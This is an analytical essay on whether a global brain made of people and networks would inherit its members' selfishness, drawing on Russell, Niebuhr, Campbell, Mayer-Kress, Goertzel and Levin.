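# Whether a Collective or Global Mind Would Inherit the Self-Interest of Its Human Members

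## What a global mind is, and how the dispute began

A global mind, or global brain, is a single thinking system that some writers believe humanity and its communication networks are now forming. People, their computers and the links between them would be parts of it, roughly as nerve cells are parts of a human brain. The idea has a long history in philosophy and social theory, and has had a small research community since the 1990s. Because people are often selfish, it raises the question of whether a mind made up of people would be selfish too. In this report, the inheritance claim is the claim that a collective mind of self-interested people would itself be self-interested.

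*The Global Brain FAQ*, written by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen for Principia Cybernetica Web, defines the global mind as a network that processes information, makes decisions, solves problems and learns new connections. No person, organisation or computer controls it, because its thinking is spread across all its parts. Heylighen also compares society to a body, in which people and their tools, buildings and cars are the flesh, and industry is the metabolism, turning ores, water and oil into goods and waste. Because people are themselves organisms, together they would form a superorganism, an organism made up of other organisms. Biologists describe ant colonies the same way.

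One can believe in the superorganism without believing in the mind, and the best-known early advocate of the social organism did exactly that.

### Society as a body, and then as a mind

People have compared society to a body since at least Aristotle, according to *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen's history of the idea. Heylighen retells the story of the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who calmed the rebellious plebeians by telling them that hands should not revolt against the other organs, since the whole body would then perish. Menenius was asking the plebeians to treat society's good as their own. Much of the later disagreement was about whether a society has a good of its own, and whether that good is the same as its members'.

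The British philosopher Herbert Spencer turned the comparison into a theory in his *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896). He argued that a society, like an animal, grows, becomes more complex as it grows, has parts that come to depend on one another, and far outlives any of them. But he thought the two differ in where consciousness is found. In the higher animals it is concentrated in one small part of the body, while in a society it is spread through all the members, and no one part feels on behalf of the rest. If Spencer is right, a society is an organism without a global mind, and it is hard to say what its selfishness would be beyond the selfishness of its members.

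Sociologists lost interest in the idea of a social organism during the twentieth century, which Heylighen attributes to objections from Marxists and free-market economists. Marxists thought that describing society as organs working in harmony hid its conflicts and so protected those in power. Free-market economists objected to portraying individuals as cells subordinate to a collective, which they saw as an excuse for totalitarian rule. The Marxist objection bears directly on the inheritance claim, since a theory that leaves out conflict between the parts cannot explain how that conflict affects the whole.

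Unlike Spencer, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, expected humanity to form a collective mind. His main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, appeared in 1955, after his death, because the Catholic Church had kept him from publishing it. Teilhard held that a layer of thought and communication was enclosing the planet, and he popularized the word noosphere (mind sphere) as its name. The word came from the Russian scientist Vladimir Vernadsky, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*. Teilhard based his prediction on what he called the law of complexity-consciousness, which holds that consciousness rises as evolution adds connections between the components of a system. On this view, the human brain, with its billions of connected cells, is the most conscious thing so far, and enough closely connected human beings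 should form "a single thinking envelope" around the earth. The argument depends on this law, which Teilhard offered as a reading of evolution's general course, without explaining how connections between people would produce one consciousness.

H. G. Wells had imagined something more modest in 1938, a permanent world encyclopaedia open to everybody, which he called the world brain. He expected it to give humanity a common purpose and resolve its conflicts. His view implies that shared knowledge would largely overcome selfishness in the world brain.

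In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from the early years of the web, Ben Goertzel notes that Teilhard expected people to become a mind rather than build one. Goertzel, an American mathematician who was designing software to make the web more intelligent, therefore distinguishes a global web mind from a global societal mind. The web mind would be an intelligent network of pages and programs that people would deal with from outside, while the societal mind would have people among its parts. Goertzel thought the web mind would come sooner and would lead to the societal one. The claim that a global mind would inherit its members' self-interest concerns the societal mind, because a web mind would not be made of people, though it might well pick up selfish habits from what they write.

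The societal mind is the kind that Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, described in the book that gave the global brain its name. He wrote it in the late 1970s, and it came out in London in 1982 as *The Awakening Earth* and in 1983 as *The Global Brain*. Starting from James Grier Miller's list of the functions that any living system must perform, Russell found that human society already had 18 of the 19 characteristics of a living organism. It lacked only reproduction, since people had not yet colonised another planet. He argued that society might also become a thinking thing, because the world's population was heading towards 10 billion, about the number of nerve cells in a brain, and a new level of organisation might appear at about that size if the units communicated well enough. He also recommended meditation as a way for individuals to bring the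 awakening closer.

The numbers do not support the argument. As Heylighen notes, the usual estimate for the brain has since risen to 100 billion cells, far more than the number of people. Even if the estimate fell again, the argument would still be weak, because a count of units does not explain how or why they would start to work as one. Goertzel, who came across the book in a shop in the early 1980s, considered it high-quality science fiction at the time.

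### How a whole becomes a part

A few years earlier, the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin had published a more useful idea in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), whose title paid tribute to Teilhard. This idea, the book's central concept, is the metasystem transition, the integration of separate systems under a new level of control.

The standard example is cells becoming a body. A single-celled organism such as an amoeba looks for its own food and divides when it has eaten enough. In an animal's body, blood brings a cell its food, chemical signals from other cells govern when it divides, and it does one job, such as contracting or carrying a nerve impulse, that would be useless to a cell living alone. Goertzel describes the change as a whole turning into a part. A million amoebas in a dish are still a million separate organisms because they lack the layer of control that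 makes many cells into one animal.

Turchin expected people to integrate as cells did when they formed multicellular organisms, through direct connections between their nervous systems. Heylighen was more careful. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, he compares human society to slime moulds and sponges, whose cells can live either alone or together, and describes it as balancing between individual selfishness and collective responsibility. In his later history of the idea, he concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism. That seems right, so the inheritance claim is about what people would produce if they completed a transition that they have at most begun. The claim also leaves open how much people would change during that transition, as cells did when they became parts of a body and stopped behaving like amoebas.

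### The Global Brain Group and Russell's question

In 1996 Heylighen and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, a small email group of researchers. Members had to have published something on the subject, and Goertzel says he only just qualified, with a rough draft on his own website. Most of the living authors in this history were members. Goertzel was struck by how little they disagreed. Nearly everyone thought that the web would become intelligent more or less by itself and that people would be drawn into it in some way.

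Earlier that year, *Wired* magazine had printed a spoof interview by David Williams in which an invented scientist announced that the human superorganism already existed and was a stupid fungus, able only to eat and grow until the food ran out. The piece annoyed Turchin, but Goertzel thought it had a serious point, because nobody had shown that a superorganism would be good for the people inside it.

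Russell raised a related worry in a thread he called "Superorganism: Sane or Insane". He thought that a civilisation as self-centred as ours would give rise to a global brain that destroys itself. Gregory Stock, a biologist who had described technological society as a superorganism in *Metaman* (1993), replied that selfishness is natural and that modern society is good in spite of it. Turchin shared Russell's low opinion of human nature but hoped that a new philosophy could help to cure it. The physicist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that a coherent global whole would restrain the selfishness of its parts, and Goertzel treated sanity as an engineering problem of getting the parts to deal with one another harmoniously. Paulo Garrido took the harshest view, in a message that Heylighen forwarded from another mailing list. He wrote that if society did turn into an organism with a brain, people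 should most probably kill it, because it would have to limit their freedom in order to exist.

Goertzel's essay is the source for all of these posts. He quotes Russell, Turchin, Mayer-Kress, Garrido and himself, sometimes with cuts, and only paraphrases Stock. He also took part in the argument. Some of the sharpest statements of Mayer-Kress's view are in Goertzel's words, and Mayer-Kress might not have put things so strongly.

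The quoted messages are undated, but the thread began no earlier than autumn 1996 and no later than 1997. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Sample Issue of 2-monthly PCP-news* (1996), a newsletter dated 6 November, Heylighen announced that the group had started its discussions and listed its web page as new on 4 October. Goertzel described the discussion as current and mentioned that his book was due out in 1997. The newsletter also lists a message from Garrido about "super-systems" on the other mailing list that autumn. If this is the message Heylighen forwarded, it would fit the earlier end of the range.

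### Three things that "inheriting" could mean

The people in this thread described their fears in different terms. Russell wrote of a "self-centred" worldview and of insanity, and Turchin of "militant individualism". These are different faults, since a person can be selfish and sane, or can ruin himself without being selfish.

Self-interest, or egoism, here means pursuing one's own good at the expense of others' when the two conflict. Somebody who eats lunch is looking after himself, but he is self-interested in this sense only if he takes the lunch from someone who needed it. Even with this definition, the claim that a whole inherits its members' self-interest could mean three quite different things. An imaginary country in a river valley, with ten million citizens who are all selfish, can illustrate them.

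(a) The whole pursues its own good at others' expense. The country dams the river to fill its reservoirs, and its downstream neighbour's farms dry up. This is group-level self-interest because the country itself benefits. Its individual citizens may get nothing, for instance if the reservoirs supply arms factories while homes go without water. A global mind would have no neighbours of its own kind to take from, so the "others" would have to be something else, perhaps its own members or other species.

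(b) The whole serves its members' selfish wishes. The citizens want cheap water and low taxes, and the government provides both. The neighbour's farms may dry up in either case, so (a) and (b) can look the same from downstream. To tell them apart, suppose the citizens all became generous overnight. In case (b) the government would open the sluices, because it had only been carrying out their wishes, while in case (a) it would keep the dam shut. Heylighen's picture of the global brain in Principia Cybernetica Web is close to (b). He expected it to take its goals from humanity and to serve even odd individual tastes, finding early jazz for one user and baroque music for another. Such a system would do selfish things for selfish users without being selfish itself.

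(c) The members' selfishness damages the whole. Each citizen digs a private well, hides his income from the tax collector and leaves the upkeep of the river banks to others. The water table falls, a flood breaks through the banks, and the country is ruined. Nobody has gained, and the country itself has not pursued any goal.

Only (a) is the inheritance claim in the strict sense, though people who find the claim plausible often seem to have (b) or (c) in mind. (b) can lead to (c), since a government that grants every selfish wish may bankrupt the country. But (c) works against (a). To build the dam, the country needs citizens who pay their taxes and engineers who turn up for work, so something must already be restraining their selfishness. Russell mainly feared the ruin in (c), and a country in that state could not have dammed the river.

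## The case that selfish people would make a selfish or self-destructive whole

Peter Russell thinks the danger in a global mind comes from the people who would be its parts. In *The Global Brain*, he argues that information has no value by itself, because people decide what to share and how to use it. If these people, whom he calls the "neurons" of the global brain, are guided by financial expediency and personal aggrandizement, their decisions are unlikely to be the best ones for humanity, and the global brain could well become insane. In his post to the Global Brain Group, he went further and predicted self-destruction.

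His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A global brain does whatever its members' decisions add up to.
2. People's values guide their decisions.
3. At present, many of those values put a person's own gain ahead of other people's welfare.
4. So, unless the values change, the global brain will act with little regard for humanity's welfare, and may destroy itself.

Decisions can combine in many ways, and the result need not resemble any of them. The claim that selfish people's decisions would "add up to" a selfish or self-destructive whole therefore needs a separate argument.

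In *Waking Up in Time*, Russell observes that humanity knows it is destroying the ecosystem it lives on and carries on regardless. Anyone would call an individual who behaved like that insane. But an individual would have the power to stop, and nobody has that power over humanity. A fisherman who knows that the cod are running out still goes to sea, because other boats would catch any fish he left. The cod disappear even though none of the crews is mad or ignorant. In *The Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1975) credits the biologist Garrett Hardin and the economist Mancur Olson with the general point that even people with full information can endanger a collective good when each does what is best for himself.

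Russell's starting point is therefore close to sense (b) of inheriting, in which the whole serves its members' selfish wishes, and his conclusion is sense (c), in which their selfishness damages the whole. Neither requires the global brain itself to be selfish, just as the fishing fleet empties the sea of fish without having a mind.

### Humanity as a cancer

Russell compares humanity to a malignant tumour. A tumour depends on the body it is part of, yet it grows as though it were separate. By growing, it may kill the body and therefore itself. He argues that people likewise depend entirely on the biosphere, while their cities spread into the countryside and their waste poisons other species.

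Russell thinks the causes match as well. Radiation, toxic chemicals or a virus can disturb a cell's genetic instructions, so that the cell follows ones that should be switched off. This usually does little harm, but if those instructions are to grow and reproduce, the cell may multiply without limit. In people, the instructions are attitudes and values. Russell calls these memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that reproduce by passing from one person to another. The harmful ones, in his view, include the belief that one's own benefit comes before that of others, and the habit of valuing possessions for the status they bring. He says these ideas may have been useful at an earlier stage of human evolution but now work like a virus.

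This second part of the comparison makes Russell's claim more modest than it sounds. If selfishness is a set of outdated beliefs, people can in principle drop them, so a global brain of selfish people is a danger now but isn't a permanent consequence of its being made of humans.

Mayer-Kress objected to the comparison with cancer because even an embryonic global brain would be a coherent global structure, which contradicts the basic definition of cancer. He thought the worldwide spread of a drug culture would be a better match.

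Whether Mayer-Kress is right depends on what the body represents, and Russell is not consistent about this. If the body is society and the rogue cells are selfish individuals, Mayer-Kress has a point, because a society overrun by selfish people would not be coherent enough to count as a global brain. But that point only concerns whether to call such a society a global brain. Russell could answer that the global brain will die before it has properly formed, and he came close to saying so when he wrote that it seemed to have turned malignant before it was fully born.

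In *Waking Up in Time*, however, the body is the biosphere and the tumour is humanity as a whole. Coherence would not protect the biosphere, because a perfectly coordinated humanity could clear the remaining forests faster than a divided one. This version is closer to sense (a), in which the whole pursues its own good at the expense of others, in this case other species. It still does not fully fit that sense, because a humanity that wrecks its own means of life is not pursuing its own good very well.

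Mayer-Kress may also have asked for more coherence than a brain needs. The blog essay *Why the Global Brain needs a Therapist*, from Utopia or Dystopia, uses the neuroscientist David Eagleman's picture of the human brain as a parliament, in which rival networks of nerve cells fight for control of behaviour. It describes the same rivalry among the countries, companies, criminal groups and charities that use the internet. So a global brain could be full of conflict and still resemble a real brain. But most people are sane even though their brains contain these rival networks, so rivalry among the parts is not enough to make the whole ill. Russell therefore needs to explain which kind of rivalry does.

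### Cells that look after themselves

In *The Global Brain*, Russell uses "synergy" to describe how the parts of a working organism spontaneously support one another and the whole by pursuing their own goals. His example is a skin cell in a finger, which takes in nourishment, gets rid of its waste, and lives and dies as a skin cell without any concern for the skin cells in a toe. By looking after itself, it also does what the rest of the body needs. An organism becomes ill when synergy drops and dies when it disappears, though single cells may live on. Russell thinks that human society today has comparatively little synergy.

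At first this seems to weaken the case. If several trillion cells can each act in their own interest and still make a healthy body, then a few billion selfish people could presumably make a healthy global brain.

The skin cell is not self-interested in the sense defined earlier, because self-interest shows only when one's own good conflicts with that of others, and on Russell's account the cell's hardly ever does. His worry must then be about people whose interests clash and who put themselves first when that happens. This is more specific than his original worry, but also weaker, because selfish motives alone no longer lead to disaster. The same people might do little harm in a society that gave them few chances to gain at one another's expense.

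Russell partly accepts this. He cites anthropologists who found little conflict or aggression in tribal groups with high synergy, and he stresses that people in these groups are not desperately trying to help each other. Instead, the groups' social and psychological structures align what each person does with what the others need. This seems to support building better institutions, but Russell says that a society's synergy reflects how its members perceive themselves in relation to the world, and that neither argument nor coercion will increase it. People will have to "evolve inwardly". He may be right that institutions work badly among people who see each other as strangers, but his tribal example does not establish whether people's perceptions or their institutions come first.

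He also understates how much a body restrains its cells. He writes that synergy implies no coercion or restraint, but an animal's body controls when its cells divide, and by his own account cancer begins when a cell stops following the proper instructions. If a body needs such controls, a society of selfish people probably needs them too, and a change of outlook might not be enough.

### Whether people would have to change

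Turchin agreed with Russell that people had to evolve inwardly, and he told the group that this was why the Principia Cybernetica project existed. The project was meant to supply a complete philosophy, based on current science, as the verbal and conceptual part of a new consciousness.

Turchin did not expect the philosophy to win by persuasion. In what he called his optimistic scenario, "militant individualism" would bring a major calamity on humanity, terrible enough to make drastic changes necessary but mild enough to leave survivors who could make them. The ideas that he and his colleagues had prepared would then have a chance to prevail. This scenario describes sense (c), with the hope that partial ruin would cure the selfishness.

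There is some reason to doubt that hardship, even combined with an ethical philosophy, makes people unselfish. Campbell draws on *Shantung Compound*, Langdon Gilkey's report on a group of missionaries and religious professors whom the Japanese interned for three or four years. Although they had a highly developed ethical philosophy, most of them gave in to greed and petty selfishness over food and living space. The experience turned Gilkey from an optimistic liberal theology to a belief that human nature is sinful. One internment camp is not enough to show how humanity would respond to a disaster, and its inmates had no power to redesign their society.

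Stock replied to Russell that selfishness is natural and that modern society is good in spite of it, which in effect denies (c). His first point does little to support that denial, since cancer is also natural. His second is harder to answer, because many large societies of ordinarily selfish people flourish, so selfishness in the parts does not always ruin the whole.

Campbell agreed with Stock that selfishness is natural. Humans who cooperate, unlike ants, also compete with each other to leave offspring, so Campbell thought that natural selection favours those who let others take the risks. He concluded that people could build cities and armies only because their cultures worked against these tendencies through moral teaching, religion and punishment. He also rejected the belief that everyone will benefit if each person pursues their own welfare, though he allowed that markets might still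 be the best way to allocate jobs. If Campbell is right, Stock's flourishing society shows that restraints on selfishness can work, but not that selfishness would be harmless without them.

Russell has moved away from blaming selfishness. In *Forgiving Humanity*, which the bookseller Next Page dates to February 2023, he argues that ever faster change puts increasing stress on people, societies and the planet until they are likely to break down. He blames nobody for this, calling it "the inevitable destiny of any intelligent technologically-empowered species". On this theory, even an unselfish species would break down if its technology advanced quickly enough. Because Russell no longer needs human selfishness to explain the breakdown, his later work gives the inheritance claim much less support than his earlier work did.

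### How loyal citizens make a selfish nation

Russell cites anthropologists who found little aggression between individuals, or between individuals and their group, in societies with high synergy. As he reports it, the finding does not cover aggression between groups, so a tribe whose members get on perfectly may still be very good at raiding its neighbours.

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr centred *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) on the claim that groups are more selfish than the people in them. According to Law & Liberty's *Reinhold Niebuhr, Christian Democratic Realist*, he argued that an individual may follow ethical norms to the point of sacrificing himself for others, but a society cannot. This is a stronger claim than Russell's, because Niebuhr thought the group adds to its members' egoism.

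In Niebuhr's explanation, someone who deals with a neighbour face to face can see what the neighbour needs, sympathise with him, and feel ashamed of treating him badly. These restraints are much weaker in a nation, because most citizens never meet the foreigners whom their country's policy harms and know little about them. Reason and sympathy, already weak in one person, have even less influence on what millions of people do together.

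Selfish impulses that would otherwise be scattered, and often opposed to one another, have a greater effect when a common cause unites them. Niebuhr added that ordinary life frustrates most people's wish for power and prestige. A clerk who will never dominate anybody can identify with his country and enjoy its victories as though they were his own. Niebuhr called this vicarious selfishness.

In Niebuhr's theory, the clerk's better impulses have the same effect. PEN America's *The Self-Deceptions of Empire* quotes his summary: "Patriotism transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism." Loyalty to the nation is altruistic compared with caring only for oneself, one's family or one's town, so it attracts people's generosity and their readiness to make sacrifices. Because this devotion feels noble, they stop examining what the nation does with it. Their uncritical support gives the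 nation its power and frees it to use that power without moral restraint.

In the imaginary country in the river valley, thoroughly selfish citizens would never finish the dam. If they loved their country, they would make sacrifices for it. Engineers would work through their holidays, households would accept rationing so that the arms factories had water, and young men would volunteer to guard the dam. The farmers downstream, outside the country, would then be worse off than if their neighbors had been selfish.

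Moral language helps keep the arrangement going. Little (1993), reassessing Niebuhr's book, notes that national politics depends on ideas of virtue and legitimacy while abusing them to serve "national egoism". Used without self-criticism, such language distracts people from statesmen's real motives. This also raises a difficulty for Niebuhr, because if the statesmen are the ones who gain, the nation may be serving their selfishness. What looks like group-level self-interest would then be a version of (b) in which only a few members' wishes count.

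Niebuhr did not think education would solve the problem. He argued against the Progressive assumption that virtue grows with knowledge, which he considered a poor basis for harmony between large groups. Wells's hopes for his world encyclopaedia, six years later, relied on something like that assumption. As Law & Liberty explains Niebuhr's view, moral considerations can influence nations but rarely prevail over what a nation sees as its interest. He expected only the opposing power of other groups to restrain an inordinately selfish group.

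Niebuhr is the first author in this debate to give real support to sense (a). He drew his evidence from history and politics, and psychologists have since been able to test experimentally his claim that groups behave worse than individuals. Even if he was right, only part of his theory is about inheritance. Vicarious selfishness and the accumulation of selfish impulses pass egoism from the members to the group, but patriotism turns the members' generosity into group selfishness. A nation's selfishness therefore does not show that its citizens are selfish, and kinder citizens will not necessarily produce a kinder nation.

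That is a problem for Russell's remedy, because people who learned to put a greater whole before themselves might just become more devoted to their own country. Russell would answer that he meant the whole of humanity, which includes foreigners, so no one would be left outside it to harm. Niebuhr thought the community of mankind was too vague to inspire such devotion.

### When nations are the parts

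Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. He called the short-sighted selfishness of nations a "secondary sin" because he thought social evolution had produced it, whereas biological evolution had produced the selfishness of individuals. Societies that taught their members courage, industry and loyalty survived, and so did the teaching. He predicted that every complex society would preach against cowardice in battle, theft within the group and lying, except possibly lying to the group's advantage. He admitted that he had not yet done the research to check this. If the prediction holds, the moral training that restrains selfishness within a group does little to protect outsiders and may even turn people against them.

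Campbell's main example was military patriotism, which he suspected was even more uniform across tribes and nations than religious ethics. It leads people to risk their lives, and their chance of having children, to save what he called a symbolic social organisation. He cited the American revolutionary Patrick Henry, who demanded liberty or death. Campbell wrote that Henry had in effect decided it was worth his life to be misruled by fellow Virginians instead of Britons. That decision is foolish as self-preservation and makes sense only as a success of the group's training. The group clearly benefits at the expense of its members as well as its enemies, so Campbell, like Niebuhr, supports sense (a) for nations.

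He saw no reason to expect evolution to correct the fault. He warned against projecting a trend towards ever higher integration from past evolution, which Teilhard had done and some believers in the global brain still do. Natural selection needs many competing units and a fairly stable environment. He thought it much more likely to improve the organisation of neighbourhood laundries than that of nations, because there are few nations and their own inventions keep changing the conditions they live in.

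Russell treats individual people as the neurons of a global mind, but its parts might instead be organised groups. Much of the activity on the world's networks comes from such groups, as Utopia or Dystopia points out, with states using the internet to spy on each other and corporations using it to fight for market share. If these groups are the parts, making individuals less selfish will not make the parts less selfish, and by Niebuhr's reasoning it could make them worse.

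Selfish nations still do not make a selfish planet. Conduct that is (a) for each nation is (c) for humanity, since two countries that fight a nuclear war with perfect discipline and self-sacrifice ruin the world they share. To show that a global mind would itself be selfish, Niebuhr or Campbell would need a loyalty that included everyone and still had someone or something to oppose. Campbell was more concerned with the wars that existing loyalties make possible. Much of his paper defends traditional values against intellectuals who despised them, but he thought the decline of those values could conceivably do some good by making people less able to wage war.

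## The case that the whole would be individualistic in a non-human way

Campbell doubted that evolution would make nations unselfish. Gottfried Mayer-Kress, the physicist in the Global Brain Group, also counted nations among the parts of a global brain and agreed that they were selfish. But he thought that a global brain, if one formed, would make it in their interest to behave well. He argued this briefly in his reply to Russell, which Goertzel quotes.

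### Selfish parts and a shared pattern

Mayer-Kress began by accepting Russell's complaint. He wrote that we should always expect the subsystems of any complex system to be self-centred, whether they are cells in a body or civilisations based on nations. So the self-centredness that alarmed Russell is not a sign of disease.

The next step is the emergence of what physicists call an order parameter, a large-scale pattern that constrains the parts that produce it. The German physicist Hermann Haken made the idea central to synergetics, the study of how systems with many parts organise themselves without a director. His *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?* (2017) illustrates it with a swimming pool. A few swimmers can go in any direction they like. As more people get in, they get in each other's way, until a few start to swim in a circle and others join them. Soon everyone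 in the pool has to go round with the rest, though nobody gave an order. The circle may run clockwise or anticlockwise, but once it has settled, one swimmer can hardly reverse it. *Applications of synergetics in psychology* (2026) adds that such a pattern is stable and therefore survives disturbances.

The swimmers form the circle, which in turn steers them. Haken calls this circular causality. He calls the constraint on the parts "enslavement", a word that many sociologists dislike because they regard people as free in their decisions. He replies that enslavement can be stronger or weaker. *Self-organization and circular causation as synergetic foundations of social interaction* (2026) quotes a gentler description, in which enslavement and "consensus finding" are two aspects of the same process, because the parts jointly produce whatever constrains them.

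Haken's other example is an audience that starts to clap in time. *Groups clapping in unison undergo size-dependent error-induced frequency increase* (2018) cites a study by Néda and colleagues, who found that applause after a performance could synchronize for a while without a conductor. They suggested that people switch to a slower way of clapping, in which their individual speeds differ less. Synchronized clapping happened only in certain cultures, so putting many people within earshot of each other is not always enough to produce it.

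Mayer-Kress argued that selfish parts would keep to a pattern because they benefit more by acting coherently. When the interests of a part and the whole compete, as in his example of paying taxes, the pattern is stable if the part recognises that it is better off supporting the larger structure.

He added that the coupling between the parts, by which he meant communication, must be so strong that "local modes cannot grow at the expense of the order parameter". In a society, he wrote, this could mean detecting and suppressing violations of global laws. A tax office does something similar when it finds people who haven't paid.

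Mayer-Kress applied this to the environment. Most nations still found it cheaper to pollute and waste energy. He thought that in a world with a global brain, China would recognise that it was better not to introduce cars on a large scale, and Brazil would find that sparing the rainforest was better for its own economy. Neither country would have to become less selfish. China has since become the world's largest car market, but this does not refute him, because he was describing a world that does not yet exist. For the same reason, his examples illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

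The swimming pool is a poor model for taxes and forests. A swimmer who turns against the current gets kicked, so nobody is tempted to try. With taxes and forests, as in the cod fishery, a cheat who isn't caught gains. The order parameter explains how people coordinate when it suits them. Where people can gain by cheating, cooperation depends mostly on detecting and suppressing cheats, and the physics does not explain who would do that or why they would do it honestly.

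Mayer-Kress and Barczys had raised part of this difficulty earlier, in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (1995). One of the open questions they ended with was what "incentive" or "driving force" makes the parts of a brain work together for the survival of the organism. They also discussed the United Nations troops in the Bosnian war, who had a common command but often acted on local decisions that directly contradicted the UN's. They thought corruption certainly played a significant role. If troops under a single command can act against it, better communication between nations may not be enough to keep them united.

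Nations are also few and very unequal, so a single large country can change the atmosphere for everyone by burning its coal. Haken says that a change in one part, or in a minority of parts, has practically no effect on an order parameter. That is true of an audience, where nobody notices if one person stops clapping, but not of the world's nations.

Even a pattern that has formed may not last. Mayer-Kress and Barczys describe a pot of fluid on a stove, which shows no structure until the heating passes a threshold and the fluid organises itself into regular rolls or hexagons. With more heat, the pattern oscillates, then becomes chaotic, and eventually breaks up into smaller and smaller vortices. They expected a global brain to appear just as suddenly, once the network had enough nodes, enough connections of the right type and enough activity. They did not say how much of each it would need,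 or what would then keep activity from rising until the pattern broke up. Haken himself warns that the order parameter is a "seductive" concept because it seems to apply to everything.

### The freest level in the hierarchy

In the text Goertzel quotes, Mayer-Kress doesn't say whether the global brain would be individualistic. That part of the argument comes from Goertzel's summary of what he took to be Mayer-Kress's essential point.

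Goertzel argues that people are individualistic because they are at the top of a hierarchy of systems. An individualistic system has more freedom than the systems inside it and the systems that contain it. A cell in an animal's body has little individualism because the body constrains it, while an amoeba has a great deal. If people became parts of a global brain, they would no longer be at the top, and the larger organism would increasingly set the limits of their freedom. Goertzel therefore describes the global brain as "almost synonymous with the decrease of human individualism". He concludes that Russell contradicts himself in fearing that it might inherit the problems of human self-centredness, though whether this follows depends on how properties pass from parts to wholes. The global brain would itself be individualistic, because it would now be at the top, but in a way that Goertzel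 calls "inhuman".

Individualism in this sense is different from self-interest. If no world government stands over the country in the river valley, the country is freer than its citizens and any alliance it belongs to, so it is individualistic by Goertzel's definition. This is true whether it builds the dam or leaves the water to its neighbour. A system at the top has the opportunity to be selfish but may not take it.

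The definition is also hard to apply, because Goertzel offers no way to measure freedom. A person can choose whom to marry, and a nation can choose whether to go to war, but it isn't clear which has more freedom.

He attributes the idea that this individualism would be inhuman to Russell, but Russell was answering a different question. Goertzel had asked the group whether the Internet might develop a sense of self like a human one. Russell replied that it would be wrong to call the new level of evolution consciousness at all, because it would be as far beyond our consciousness as our consciousness is beyond life as a simple organism knows it. He therefore saw little point in discussing whether the superorganism would have a self like ours, and he did not mention freedom or individualism.

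If a global mind would be as far above people as people are above bacteria, Russell's own fear that it might inherit human greed is harder to explain. People don't inherit the concerns of bacteria. Goertzel noticed this tension, and wrote that Russell still worried that human flaws might "poison" the greater being. The comparison doesn't support hopes for a benign global mind either, because nobody can promise that such a mind would be kind if they can't imagine what it would be like.

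### Measuring a self by its goals

Haken thought that ascribing some kind of mind to groups might be an interesting speculation. But he pointed out that a psychologist can verify that consciousness exists by looking into his own, while a sociologist has no such way to check for it in a group. A theory of non-human individualism would be easier to test if it did not depend on consciousness.

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, defines an individual as a set of parts that work together towards specific goals. He measures its size by the most distant events, in space and time, that it can detect and try to influence. He calls this boundary a "cognitive light cone", after the diagrams used in relativity theory. A tick's cone is tiny, because it senses only what is next to it and remembers very little. A dog remembers a good deal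 but cannot care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. People can plan decades ahead, and some worry about the eventual fate of the sun.

Levin uses "goal" in the engineer's sense. A thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees because it measures the temperature, compares it with 20 and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Apart from a few remarks, he makes no claims about consciousness, so a system can have goals in this sense without feeling anything.

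An investigator could look for signs of Goertzel's "inhuman" individualism by disturbing the system and watching what it restores. If the world's people and networks kept restoring some condition that none of them individually aimed at, that would be evidence of a goal belonging to the whole.

### What cells do together

Levin reports several tests of this kind that biologists have done on embryos and animals. In one set, they disturbed tadpoles' development so that the eyes, jaws and other parts of the face were in the wrong places. The tadpoles mostly still became frogs with normal faces. The organs moved along routes they never take in ordinary development and stopped when they reached roughly the right arrangement. In salamanders, a tail grafted onto the side of the body slowly turns into a limb.

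About ten cells normally make up the circumference of a developing kidney tubule. When experimenters made the cells much larger, single cells bent around themselves to form tubules of the same diameter. A fixed instruction to each cell, such as "join up with nine others", would not produce this result, so whatever regulates the process must respond to the tubule's diameter.

A face or a limb is much too large for one cell to measure, so Levin concludes that the goal of building such a structure belongs to the collective. He thinks the same is true of people, and in *Bioelectric networks* (2023) he describes each of us as a huge number of cells with "goals, preferences, and memories that belong to the whole and not to its parts".

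In his explanation, the cells manage this by sharing information. Gap junctions, channels that cells can open or close, carry electrical signals between many neighbouring cells. A cell deep inside a tissue can receive signals about conditions at the tissue's edge. Because linked cells respond to the same information, they can correct errors that none of them could detect alone.

If he is right, interfering with the electrical signals should change whether cells behave as parts of a body. Levin cites experiments in which changing the voltage of a particular group of cells in tadpoles made normal pigment cells behave like a spreading cancer, although nobody had altered the tadpoles' genes. The pigment cells also seemed to act as a group. Chance determined which tadpoles were affected, but within any one tadpole either all the pigment cells changed or none did. In other experiments, researchers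 introduced human genes that normally cause tumours, and prevented the tumours by making the voltage across the cells' membranes more negative.

These are the most useful experiments for Levin's theory, because they intervene on something that should matter if the theory is right. They don't fully isolate it, since changing a cell's voltage can affect more than its communication with its neighbours. The tadpole faces would also be just as remarkable if described as error correction, without any mention of selves. Levin accepts that this is partly a choice of metaphor, and wants to judge each metaphor by whether it helps scientists predict and control what happens. His later *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) presents the gap-junction account as a hypothesis about one way many small selves could combine into a larger one.

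### Equally selfish, with a larger self

Levin writes that healthy cells and cancer cells are "equally selfish", but that healthy cells defend a larger self. When a cell loses its electrical connections, the self it defends shrinks to the cell alone, and it treats the rest of the body as an environment to exploit. Its time horizon shrinks too. Healthy cells help to maintain a body for up to a hundred years, while a tumour may kill the body, and itself, within a year.

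This changes the lesson of Russell's comparison between humanity and cancer. Russell wanted people to become less self-centred, but on Levin's account the cure would be to reconnect them without making them any less selfish. Levin even supposes that cells first joined together out of a kind of greed for information, which helped them predict their surroundings, and that their behaviour looks like cooperation only from the level of the whole. Like Mayer-Kress, he relies on coupling, but he expects it to do more. Mayer-Kress's nations support the whole because doing so benefits them, while Levin's cells no longer have a separate interest to weigh against it.

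Goertzel thinks a cell in a body is less individualistic than an amoeba, while Levin thinks it is just as selfish. Both can be right, because Goertzel means how much freedom the cell has and Levin means whose good it serves.

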